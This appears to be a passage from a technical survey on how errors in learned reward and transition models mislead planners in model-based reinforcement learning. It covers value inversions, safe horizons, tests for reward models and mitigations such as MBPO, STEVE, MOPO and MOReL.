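A learned reward model and the true reward function form the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues studied. The 2026 paper also shows that reward errors can reverse the ranking of two policies in cases where transition errors cannot. Suppose that pressing button A earns 1 in every state and pressing button B earns nothing. A reward model that swaps these rewards ranks "always press B" above "always press A". No error in the transition model can cause this reversal, because the reward does not depend on the state.

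The central theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open set, in environments with a finite number of states and actions. A policy is a table giving the probability of each action in each state. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy that results from slightly changing any combination of its probabilities. The theorem therefore covers the set of all policies but not a list of 1,000 policies.

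On such a set, a value inversion must exist unless one of the two value functions gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies in exactly the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved this for reward functions, and the 2026 paper extends it to transition models. A learned model can't be expected to rank every policy exactly right, so in practice an inversion nearly always exists.

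The proof uses small changes to a policy. For example, suppose that raising one probability, p, increases the predicted return by 1 per unit and the real return by 0.6, while raising another, q, increases the predicted return by 0.5 and the real return by 0.8. The model correctly predicts that raising either probability helps. But raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.01 changes the predicted return by +0.005 and the real return by −0.002, so the old and new policies form an inverted pair.

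A combination like this exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero, and the paper proves that the two value functions then rank all policies identically. This step is the hard part of the proof, and it relies on a policy's value being a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities.

Planners such as random shooting compare a finite list of plans, which the theorem does not cover. For finite lists, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward function, there is a different reward function that never reverses the true ranking of policies, although it may rate some policies as equal when their true rewards differ. The 2026 paper adds a technical condition missing from the original statement. Training will not necessarily find such a reward function.

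The 2026 paper shows that the same guarantee fails for transition models, but its counterexample is harmless. It uses three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so no model's ranking can differ from the true model's, even without reversing any pair.

### The safe horizon

An inversion matters little if the differences in return are tiny. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the real return of π must exceed that of π′ by more than ε, and the model must prefer π′ by more than ε. Short effective horizons rule out inversions of this size. For rewards between 0 and 1, the longest effective horizon that guarantees there are none is

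H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

where δ is the transition error written as ε_P in the simulation lemma.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives

H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11 steps

which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. The largest possible return over this horizon is 11, so the guarantee allows inversions of up to 9% of the full range.

The derivation uses Lobel and Parr's tight bound on the value error, which is 1 in this example. If one policy's true value is more than 1 below another's, but the model predicts that it is more than 1 above, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2. At least one of the errors would then exceed the bound.

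Longer horizons require much more accurate models. When ε is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so extending the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101 requires a transition model 100 times as accurate. MuZero's effective horizon on Atari is about 333 steps, which would require a δ below about 0.000009.

The published formula assumes that the reward function is correct. Allowing for a reward error of up to 0.01 at every step reduces the safe horizon from 11 steps to about 10.5. With reward errors of this size, the transition model is the main limit on the horizon, as in the simulation lemma.

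### From an inverted pair to a real loss

The theorem proves that an inverted pair exists, but not that a planner will find it. The two policies might both be so poor that the planner never chooses either. Even if it chooses the worse one, the loss may be small; in the example with p and q, it was 0.002.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to sets that contain only policies close to the best. This does not answer the objection, because if every policy in the set has a real return within 0.1 of the best, an inversion between two of them can lower the real return by at most 0.1. The extension shows that inversions can also occur among good policies, but not that they do much harm.

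Some inversions are large, but δ alone is a poor guide to the actual loss. The paper gives examples with three states, a discount factor of 0.9 and policies that vary in a single probability. The largest possible return is 10. For one pair of transition models, with δ = 0.64, the model predicted that one policy would return 4.35 more than another, but in the environment it returned 4.35 less. A second pair, with δ = 0.81, had a largest inversion of only 0.66, and a third, with δ = 0.14, had none among these policies. The formula allowed inversions of up to 8.52, 8.79 and 5.58 respectively.

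Where the errors occur also matters. In the grid world of Wang and colleagues, the planner rounded predicted positions to whole cells before looking up their values. Planning success stayed level while the errors were too small to change the cell, then collapsed when they became larger. The planner cannot exploit such small errors because they do not change the score of any plan.

The theorem also does not account for how the planner searches. The same model can be safe with a short search and harmful with a longer one. On the Wall task, for example, extra rounds of search turned successful plans into failures.

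## How can a reward model be tested before a planner relies on it?

A reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still send the agent the wrong way, as the one in the corridor did. A test is more likely to catch such a model if it resembles what the planner does. The tests that are easiest to run compare single predictions with recorded rewards, but the most informative ones run the planner and carry out its chosen plans, which requires a simulator or a robot whose failures would do little harm.

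### Error on held-out steps

The usual test is to hold some recorded episodes out of training and compute the average squared error of the predicted rewards on them. Whole episodes should be held out because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a model that has memorised one frame will do well on the next.

A reward model's average error is a poor guide to which of its errors matter for planning. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and a single reward of 1. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.001. A model that predicts the reward at the right step, but adds 0.05 to every prediction, has a mean squared error of 0.0025. The second model has the larger error, but it ranks plans of equal length perfectly, while the first gives them all the same score.

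The held-out steps also come from the agent's past behaviour. If the agent walks right from cell 2 in every recorded episode in the corridor, the test will miss the reward model's false +10 for moving left. And the test uses real states, while the planner applies the reward model mostly to imagined ones.

### Reward error and scores in five model designs

*Models, Pixels, and Rewards* measured how well reward error predicts an agent's score. One of its five designs predicts only rewards, and the other four also predict images. Those four differ in whether the transition model works with latent states or images, and whether the reward model takes the latent state or the predicted image as input. All five used the same planner on seven simulated control tasks, with a maximum score of 1,000.

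In the online setting, each agent collected its own data over 1,000 episodes. For the fixed-data setting, the researchers pooled the episodes from all the agents, which gave 1.25 million training examples per task, and trained every design on the same pool. These were the correlations between error and score:

| Task | Range of scores, fixed data | Reward error, fixed data | Reward error, online | Image error, online |
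|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 217 to 503 | −0.98 | −0.09, 0.17 | −0.96, −0.92 |
| Arm, reaching | 981 to 999 | −0.62 | 0.63, 0.25 | −0.36, −0.88 |
| Cart and pole, swinging up | 258 to 685 | −0.53 | −0.69, 0.72 | −0.94, −0.74 |
| Cart and pole, balancing | 411 to 979 | 0.86 | −0.85, 0.93 | −0.93, −0.81 |
| Finger, spinning an object | 148 to 373 | −0.47 | 0.93, 0.35 | −0.08, −0.03 |
| Ball in cup | 910 to 996 | 0.58 | 0.33, 0.75 | 0.08, −0.03 |
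| Walker, walking | 300 to 731 | −0.61 | 0.94, −0.84 | −0.72, −0.26 |

A useful error measure should give correlations close to −1, because lower error should go with higher scores. On the fixed data, the correlation was negative on five of the seven tasks, and the researchers call the relationship strong. That seems overstated, since each correlation rests on only five models. Five unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation stronger than about 0.88 in either direction one time in twenty, and only the cheetah task's correlation of −0.98 is stronger than that. In the reaching and ball tasks, every design scored above 900, so there was little difference in scores for the error measure to explain.

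The +0.86 for balancing the pole is harder to dismiss, because the two designs with the largest reward errors, 0.22 and 0.23, scored 979 and 924, while the design with the smallest error, 0.14, scored 544.

The online correlations come from two designs, which the researchers trained at several sizes to vary the errors. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the design that works with images throughout, and the second is for the one that works with latent states throughout. Lower image error correlated with a higher score in 13 of the 14 cases, although some of these correlations are close to zero. Lower reward error correlated with a higher score in only 4.

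The researchers attribute this to exploration. A model that fits its data closely may predict high rewards only in familiar states, so the planner keeps returning to them. If a model instead overestimates rewards in unfamiliar states, the planner sends the agent there, and the agent may find higher rewards to learn from. The reward-only design scored 205 on the ball task with its own data and 985 with the pooled data, which shows that exploration matters.

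It is less clear whether optimism is the reason, and the researchers present that idea as speculation. They also trained the models on cheetah data that contained only low rewards and tested them on high ones. The two designs that did best on the cheetah task, both online and with fixed data, underestimated the high rewards. A simpler reason for the odd correlations may be that when an agent is stuck among states with almost no reward, its rewards are easy to predict and its score is low.

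Predicting rewards alone worked poorly on the harder tasks. With fixed data, the reward-only design scored 216.8 on the cheetah running task, compared with 502.6 for the best design that also predicted images. The reward-only network was much smaller, with about 80,000 parameters against more than five million. But size does not seem to fully explain the gap, because a full-sized latent model without image prediction did no better overall.

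### Better predictions, worse plans

Accurate state predictions don't guarantee good plans either. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the agent needs a model that leads to high rewards. They used the planner from PETS, which computes rewards from a formula, so their results concern only the transition model.

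"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" tests 1,000 dynamics models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. It compares the probability each model gave to recorded next states with the reward the agent earned by planning with that model. On data from expert runs, better predictions tended to go with higher rewards, but on data spread over the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear trend.

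They also made a bad model on purpose. Starting from a cart-pole model that yielded a reward of 176, they used an evolutionary search to find last-layer weights that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of accuracy on held-out data. The resulting model yielded 98, averaged over five trials, and its predictions on the held-out data were slightly better than before. The experiment does not measure how common such models are, since ordinary training does not search for them, but it proves that a low held-out error cannot rule them out. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed the proposed remedies and wrote that the best way to learn a model was still unresolved.

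Singh found a more striking mismatch in the TwoRoom environment. Three versions of LeWorldModel, evaluated on the same 50 episodes at each distance, gave these results:

| One-step error (1 = predicting no movement) | Success, goal 25 frames ahead | Success, goal 100 frames ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

Planning worked better with more accurate models when goals were near, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant goals. With a shorter limit of 50 steps, the two more accurate models left the agent farther from a distant goal, on average, than random actions did, because the agent travelled too far. Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to choose extreme actions, but did not test this. The cause could instead be that the least accurate model took one frame as input while the others took three.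 The planner minimised the distance to a goal state, so this too is evidence about state prediction and not about a learned reward.

### Detecting rare rewards

For sparse rewards, a better measure than average error is the detection rate, the share of real rewards that the model predicts. Lee and colleagues used it to find that DreamerV3 missed most of the rewards in Crafter. A test also needs to measure the share of predicted rewards that are real. Suppose 10,000 held-out steps contain 20 rewards, and the model predicts 15 of them along with 60 that never came. The model is correct on 99.35% of the steps and detects 75% of the rewards. But four out of five of its predicted rewards are false, and a planner could choose a plan because of any of these false predictions.

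Wang and colleagues show how a single missed event can ruin planning. They trained a network on 12,000 steps of random movement in their grid world, during which the agent rarely picked up the key that opens the door. One number in the state is 1 if the agent is carrying the key and 0 otherwise. The network's mean squared error on this number was only 0.07, but when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19. The door opens only if the number is above 0.5, so it stayed shut in every imagined trajectory and the planner never reached the goal. The network's total error was no larger than that of other models that succeeded 97% of the time.

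Counting only errors in the task-relevant parts of the state would not have solved this problem. That measure tracked planning success closely across all 55 models, but the researchers had added noise to 48 of them. Among the seven trained networks, the correlation between this error and success was +0.43, so lower error went, if anything, with worse planning. A network trained without the irrelevant parts of the state had the lowest relevant error of all, but planning with it succeeded 4% of the time because its imagined trajectories drifted away from its training data.

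The planner in these tests used the true reward, but a reward model can fail in the same way if it misses the event that produces the reward. The detection rate would reveal this failure if the held-out data contain enough of these events to estimate that rate.

### Predicted and real returns of whole trajectories

The next test is to run a recorded sequence of actions through the world model from the same starting state and compare the total predicted reward with the total real reward. Unlike the single-step tests, this applies the reward model to imagined states. It also tolerates small timing errors, as it should, because a reward predicted one step late hardly changes the return.

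However, the recorded sequences are only those that some agent chose to carry out. A planner considers many others, and the predictions for those may be much worse, as He and colleagues found with MuZero. In the corridor, the predicted and real returns for a recorded walk from cell 2 to the goal are both 6.20, so the faulty reward model passes the test.

A small error in the return can also matter more than a large one. If the model overestimates the return of one poor plan by 1 and predicts the others accurately, the planner may choose that plan, whereas a much larger error shared by every plan doesn't change its choice. When Lambert and colleagues proposed models that predict whole trajectories, they made the related point that the planner's choice depends on how the trajectories rank relative to each other.

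### Ranking the planner's own candidates

To test the ranking, a researcher can save the plans that the planner compared, carry out each one from the same starting state, and check whether the predicted order matches the real one. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when they are opposite. The quality of the top-ranked plans is also worth checking, since the planner uses only those.

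In the corridor, the planner in cell 2 has eight possible plans of three moves. With the false +10 for moving left from cell 2, they score as follows:

| Plan | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| left, right, left | 17.20 | −2.71 |
| left, left, left | 8.29 | −2.71 |
| left, left, right | 8.29 | −2.71 |
| left, right, right | 8.29 | −2.71 |
| right, right, right | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| right, left, left | 6.20 | −2.71 |
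| right, left, right | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| right, right, left | −2.71 | −2.71 |

The only good plan shares fifth place, so this test catches the error that the recorded walk to the goal missed.

The candidate plans used to test a reward model should come from the planner's search, not from random actions. After several rounds of the cross-entropy method, the remaining plans resemble each other and all have high predicted returns. They are harder to rank than random plans, and their predicted returns are more likely to be high because of the model's errors.

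Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, examined which errors disturb the ranking. They took 300 candidate plans from each starting state and compared the predicted final latent state of each plan, pⱼ, with the encoding of the state it really led to, zⱼ. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

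where p̄ and z̄ are averages over the 300 plans. The first part is the error that all the plans share, and the second is the error in the differences between them.

Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task. The shared error made up most of the total error in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking and the top 30 plans more than correcting only the shared error did, even though it left a larger total error.

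By contrast, in a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, where the agent carried out the average of the selected plans, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. The shared error can matter partly because the planner scored plans by their squared distance from a goal. Shifting every predicted state by the same amount can bring some states closer to the goal and move others away.

A planner that adds up predicted rewards ranks equally long plans the same way even if every predicted return is off by the same amount. When testing a reward model on such plans, it therefore makes sense to subtract the average error in the returns and examine the remaining error.

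The main drawback of this test is that it has to restore the same state hundreds of times, which is easy in most simulators but rarely possible with a robot. A good ranking also may not lead to better behaviour. In 72 runs, Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel with six different objectives, some of which reduced the error in the differences between plans, but they could not confirm that this improved planning compared with ordinary training of the same length.

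### Promised and delivered return

A simpler test needs only one real run per decision. The planner chooses a plan, the agent carries it out, and the researcher subtracts the real return from the predicted one. In the corridor, the chosen plan has a predicted return of 17.20 and a real return of −2.71. The agent should carry out the whole plan without replanning, because replanning changes the actions whose return was predicted. If the planner adds a value at the end of the plan, the researcher should either leave that value out of the comparison or let the real run continue until the end of the episode.

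Some gap is normal because of the optimizer's curse, and it need not mean that the planner is doing badly.

A reward model can be poor even if the gap between predicted and delivered return is zero. A model that misses every sparse reward predicts zero return, and an agent that plans with it usually earns none. Evaluators should therefore also compare the delivered return with a reference, such as the return from random actions or from the same planner with a perfect simulator.

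It also helps to repeat the measurement with different amounts of search, as Tian and colleagues did. If the predicted return keeps rising as search increases while the actual return falls, the planner is exploiting errors in the model.

Finding rare failures requires testing many plans. If one chosen plan in 100 relies on a serious false reward, a test with 50 plans has a 61% chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 plans.

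### Swapping in the true reward or the true dynamics

A large gap does not show whether the reward model or the transition model is at fault. In a simulator, a researcher can replace either of them with the real thing and run the same planner with all four combinations:

| | True dynamics | Learned transition model |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | Tests the planner alone | Tests the transition model |
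| **Learned reward** | Tests the reward model on real outcomes | The complete agent |

In the corridor example, replacing the reward model makes the agent go to the goal. Replacing the transition model has no effect because that model was already correct.

The planner should first be tested with the true dynamics and true reward, to measure how well it can do without model errors. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* ran this test and called it Oracle. With the true simulator, the planner scored 926 on the walking task but only 85 on reaching, where the five learned models scored between 480 and 801 online. The reward for reaching is sparse and the planner looks only a short way ahead, so with exact rewards most plans probably scored zero. A learned model that wrongly predicts small rewards near the target might help such a planner, although the paper did not test this. Because the Oracle replaces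 both the dynamics and the reward, it cannot show which one caused a difference in score.

Wang and colleagues used the true reward with learned or deliberately flawed transitions, which isolates errors in the predicted states. If a reward model takes latent states as input, testing it with the true dynamics means running the candidate plans in the simulator, encoding the resulting images, and applying the reward model to those encodings.

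Min and colleagues did the equivalent for a planner that measures distance to a goal. They scored the same 300 plans twice, first using the final state that LeWorldModel predicted and then using the encoding of the real final state. They compared both rankings with how close each plan physically came to the goal. On Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target, using the real final state raised the rank correlation from 0.464 to 0.975, so nearly all of the ranking error came from the predictions. On PushT, the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so the predictions caused only part of the error, and the encoding or the distance measure also contributed. On a task with a cube, the correlation stayed near zero both times, so a better transition model would not have helped.

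Replacing the learned reward model with the true reward function can be a misleading test when the transition model is poor. In Talvitie's Shooter game, someone who saw only the run with the true reward function might have blamed the poor result on the transition model alone. They might also have missed that a reward model trained on the transition model's flawed images could compensate for its errors.

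Of the studies of prediction error and planning from 2020 and 2026, only *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* measured the error of a learned reward model. None of them ran all four combinations with a learned reward model. Much of the advice about testing reward models is therefore based on experiments with predicted states.

### Comparing reward functions directly

When the true reward function is available, a researcher can also compare it with the learned one without running a planner. Squared error is a poor measure for this comparison, because two reward functions can assign different rewards everywhere and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, the added terms cancel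 except for the first and last. The last shrinks towards zero as the trajectory gets longer, and the first is the same for every plan that starts in the same state.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores these differences. It first removes any shaping by converting each reward function to a standard form:

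C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Raising Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel, and the other terms do the same for Φ(s′) and for constants. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of transitions:

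distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues developed EPIC as an alternative to the common method of training a policy on the learned reward and watching what it does. With that method, a failure of the training algorithm looks like a fault in the reward model, and a real fault in the reward model can go unnoticed. Suppose the true order of preference among three states is A, B, C, but the model has learned A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears to behave correctly until A becomes unreachable, when it goes to C, the worst of the three. EPIC can detect the wrong order in advance.

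They also proved that a small distance limits the loss from using the wrong reward function:

loss ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the best policies would make. With uniform coverage, it is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In the corridor, that is 50, which makes the bound 8,000 times the distance times the size of the rewards. An agent in cell 2 can lose at most 16.2, so the distance would have to be below about 0.002 for the bound to be useful. The paper's experiments, in which the distance predicted how well trained policies did, are better support for using the distance in practice.

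EPIC can treat two reward functions as equivalent even when they lead a planner to act differently, because its theory assumes that trajectories never end. In the corridor, the episode ends at the goal, so adding 3 to every reward made wandering worth more than reaching the goal. Adding a constant does not affect EPIC, so it would report a distance of 0 between the original and altered rewards.

Shaping can also mislead a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. Suppose the corridor's reward model contains shaping with Φ = 20 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. Any move that ends in cell 1 then gains 18 in reward, and any move that starts there loses 20. With discounting, these cancel out over an endless trajectory, but the plan left, left, left ends before all the losses are counted. It scores 11.87, more than the 6.20 for walking to the goal. A value function trained on the same shaped rewards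 would correct this if the planner added its estimate for the plan's final state.

EPIC also scores transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 5, because it draws states independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward model has no training data for these transitions, and proposes a distance called DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics to keep the comparison close to transitions that can occur. The problem is smaller for a reward model R̂(s, a), which doesn't take the next state as an input, though it may still have to score actions the agent never tried.

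Impossible transitions can also hide a real disagreement. If two reward functions favor opposite behavior but both give an enormous reward for the same impossible transition, their correlation over all transitions will be close to 1. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, which means roughly that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns the agent could get. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) continues this work for cases where only a few of the possible transitions are available.

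The choice between EPIC and DARD depends on whether the environment might change. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, which is reasonable for an agent that plans in the environment it learned from. EPIC is meant to cover new dynamics as well, which matters if designers want to reuse the reward model on a different robot. Both methods compare the reward model with the true reward function or a good substitute. That function doesn't define a correct reward for an imagined state that could never occur, so neither method would have shown which reward model could work on the malformed explosions in Talvitie's game.

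## What limits the damage from a wrong reward model?

A designer who finds that a planner relies on incorrect reward predictions can let the agent collect more data or make the planner rely less on uncertain predictions. The better choice depends mostly on whether the agent can be allowed to make mistakes in the real environment.

### Trying the overrated plan

When the corridor agent acts on the false +10, it receives −1 and adds the correction to its record. Planning makes this data collection efficient because the agent tries the plans its model overrates. MBPO uses the same cycle, typically retraining its model after every 1,000 real steps.

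Retraining works only if the model can represent the correction. A network limited to the distance-based shortcut that caused the original mistake must make the same prediction, p, for moving left from cell 2 and right from cell 4. After k moves left and one move into the goal, the squared error is smallest at

p = (10 − k) / (k + 1)

The value of p is 4.5 after one move left, and it approaches −1 without reaching it. The three-move planner prefers left whenever p is above −1, so this agent never learns to head for the goal.

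Fresh data also corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. If the model predicts −1 for the move into the goal, the planner will tend to avoid that move and may never collect the data that would correct the error. Some random exploration helps. A wrong move does little harm in a simulator, but a robot may break something, and in DyNA-PPO's setting each new batch of measurements takes a round of laboratory work.

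### Replanning and shorter horizons

Replanning at every step limits errors in the predicted states, and Gammelli and colleagues describe such feedback as essential for adapting to unexpected changes. But replanning did not get the corridor agent out of its loop between cells 1 and 2, because plans from both cells could reach the false reward.

The planner can also shorten its planning horizon by using a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the task. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues argued for this in 2015 in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. A longer horizon lets the planner choose among more policies, and with little data it may choose one that looks good only because of errors in the model. In their experiments on small random problems, the best planning horizon grew with the amount of data.

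The simulation lemma shows the trade-off. For rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that plans with γ in a task whose discount factor is γ_task loses at most

[ 1/(1 − γ_task) − 1/(1 − γ) ] + 2γ ε_P / (1 − γ)²

The first part of the bound is the reward the planner may miss by ignoring the distant future, and the second is twice the value error from a wrong transition model. Suppose γ_task is 0.99. With ε_P = 0.005, the bound is 99 for planning with a discount factor of 0.99 and 74.5 for planning with 0.98, so the shorter horizon has the better guarantee. With ε_P = 0.001, the bounds are 19.8 for 0.99 and 54.9 for 0.98, so the full horizon is better. The bounds are too loose for choosing a discount factor, but they show why the choice should depend on the data. The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is a related limit.

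### MBPO's short rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separated the length of the imagined trajectories from the length of the task. MBPO repeats these steps:

1. Train seven networks on all the real data, each predicting the next state and reward.
2. Act in the environment with the current policy and store the results.
3. Pick real states from the record. From each, follow the current policy for k steps in the model, choosing one of the networks at random for each step.
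4. Train the policy on the imagined steps with Soft Actor-Critic, which also learns a value function for what follows.

Each trajectory branches from a real state, so even a short one can start late in a 1,000-step task. The agent generates 400 of these trajectories for every real step.

Their theory compares the policy's real return with a branched return, in which the agent follows the old policy in the environment and then the new policy in the model for k steps. Combining two terms of their bound gives

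real return ≥ branched return − 2 Rmax [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here ε_π measures how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the transition error under the new policy. A longer branch reduces the first term and increases the second. Adding a step to a branch of length k improves the bound if

ε_m < γᵏ ε_π

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, raising the model error from 0.09 to 0.11 reduces the best rollout length from 11 steps to 0, which means not using the model at all.

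Under an earlier version of the bound, zero steps was always best, because the bound assumed the model's error would grow by 2ε_π under the new policy. Janner and colleagues measured the growth and found it was slower for models trained on more data. They justify using the model more by this measurement than by the theory alone.

On the Ant task, where a four-legged robot runs, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million. Soft Actor-Critic learned only slightly faster when it was given as many updates per real step as MBPO but no model data. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the branches from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step branches kept much of the benefit, 200-step branches did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

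The Hopper policy's predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. So there was little sign that the policy exploited the model's errors. But MBPO was also retraining the model on fresh data, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of that retraining.

Later methods choose the rollout length according to the state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly. The 2026 work on adaptive rollout truncation applies a similar idea to fixed datasets.

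### Weighting rollouts by disagreement

STEVE (stochastic ensemble value expansion) combines several rollout lengths instead of choosing one. Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, use it to compute better targets for training a value function. Leaving out the possibility that the episode ends, the target with i imagined steps is

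Tᵢ = r + γ r̂₁ + … + γⁱ r̂ᵢ + γⁱ⁺¹ Q(ŝᵢ, aᵢ)

The first reward is real and the others are predictions. T₀ uses neither the reward model nor the transition model.

STEVE trains four transition models, four reward models and four value functions. Every combination gives its own estimate, so there are 64 for each length. STEVE computes their mean and variance, and then weights the mean for each length by

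wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²)

For example, suppose the means for zero, one and two imagined steps are 6, 7 and 12, with variances of 4, 1 and 16. The weights are 0.19, 0.76 and 0.05, and the target is 7.05. A plain average would be 8.33, because it gives the uncertain estimate of 12 the same weight as the other two.

Buckman and colleagues first tested STEVE on a chain of states with one possible action, using a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time. A method with a fixed rollout length diverged, while STEVE found the correct values with about half as many samples as model-free learning. With a perfect model, both methods needed a fifth as many samples as model-free learning.

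The ablations used Humanoid, a difficult simulated walking task. Three ensemble variants, which used a fixed rollout length, a uniform average over lengths, or weights that declined at a fixed rate, learned quickly at first, but the model-free baseline later overtook them. STEVE learned faster than the baseline and finished with a higher score. This suggests that the weighting matters more than the extra networks, though Buckman and colleagues ran each ablation only twice. The ensembles also take more computation to train and run, and STEVE used a second graphics processor in the timing tests.

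### A penalty for uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed record, rules out correction by trial. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to this setting by subtracting a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The number u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty for it. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as one iteration of MBPO, because the agent fits the model once and then trains on penalised rollouts.

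In the theory, u is an upper limit on the transition error, and λ is γ Rmax/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and Rmax. The penalty then covers the most that a wrong next state could add to the return, so a policy's penalised return never exceeds its real one. The best policy under the penalised rewards, π̂, satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ U(π)

for every policy π, where U(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along imagined trajectories. The policy that collected the data should have a small U, so the agent should do about as well as that policy or better.

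This λ is very conservative. With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, it is 99, so a transition error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the largest possible reward. The agent also cannot compute a guaranteed limit on its own error. Yu and colleagues therefore replace that limit with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and leave λ for the designer to tune.

The ablations compared average returns on four tasks. The first two use data from partly trained agents. In the other two, the agent learns from recordings of a running cheetah or ant but is rewarded for jumping or for running at a 30-degree angle, respectively.

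| Method | Cheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Penalty from disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| No penalty | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Penalty from the true transition error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

The penalty barely changed the average score for the cheetah with mixed data, but it made a large difference when the task required unfamiliar movements. The jumping result without a penalty is unreliable because its standard deviation was 5,625 over six seeds, and ordinary MBPO scored 2,971 on the same task. The ant result is clearer because MBPO also failed on that task, scoring 14.

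MOPO can outperform the best trajectory in its data, which scored 1,809 on the jumping task and 2,312 on the ant task. But it failed when Yu and colleagues changed the direction the ant had to run to 60 or 90 degrees.

### When a penalty helps and when it hurts

Suppose that the corridor agent must learn from its original record. The reward model predicts +10 for moving left from cell 2, a move the record lacks, with an uncertainty of 4. The recorded moves have an uncertainty of 0. The plan left, right, left makes the doubtful move first and third, so its penalised score is

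17.20 − λ (4 + 0.81 × 4) = 17.20 − 7.24λ

The familiar plan right, right, right scores 6.20 whatever λ is. The choice changes when λ passes 1.52:

| λ | Familiar plan | Unfamiliar plan | Choice | Real return if the +10 is false | Real return if the +10 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | 17.20 | Unfamiliar | −2.71 | 17.20 |
| 1 | 6.20 | 9.96 | Unfamiliar | −2.71 | 17.20 |
| 2 | 6.20 | 2.72 | Familiar | 6.20 | 6.20 |

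With λ = 2, the penalty prevents the mistake. But if moving left from cell 2 really earned +10, the same penalty would make the agent reject the better plan and earn 11 less. The record, the model and the uncertainty are identical in the two cases, so the agent cannot tell which case it is in. A designer can choose λ only by judging which mistake would be worse, or by testing policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

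### Halting at unfamiliar actions

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a threshold in place of a gradual penalty. Their method trains four transition models with different starting weights and measures the largest distance between any two predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖ fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a) ‖

If this exceeds a threshold, the imagined trajectory moves to an extra state called HALT and stays there, receiving −κ at every step. Suppose the detector flags moving left from cell 2, and κ is 10. A three-move plan starting with that move scores 10 − 9 − 8.1 = −7.1, so the agent goes right, even though the model still predicts the false +10.

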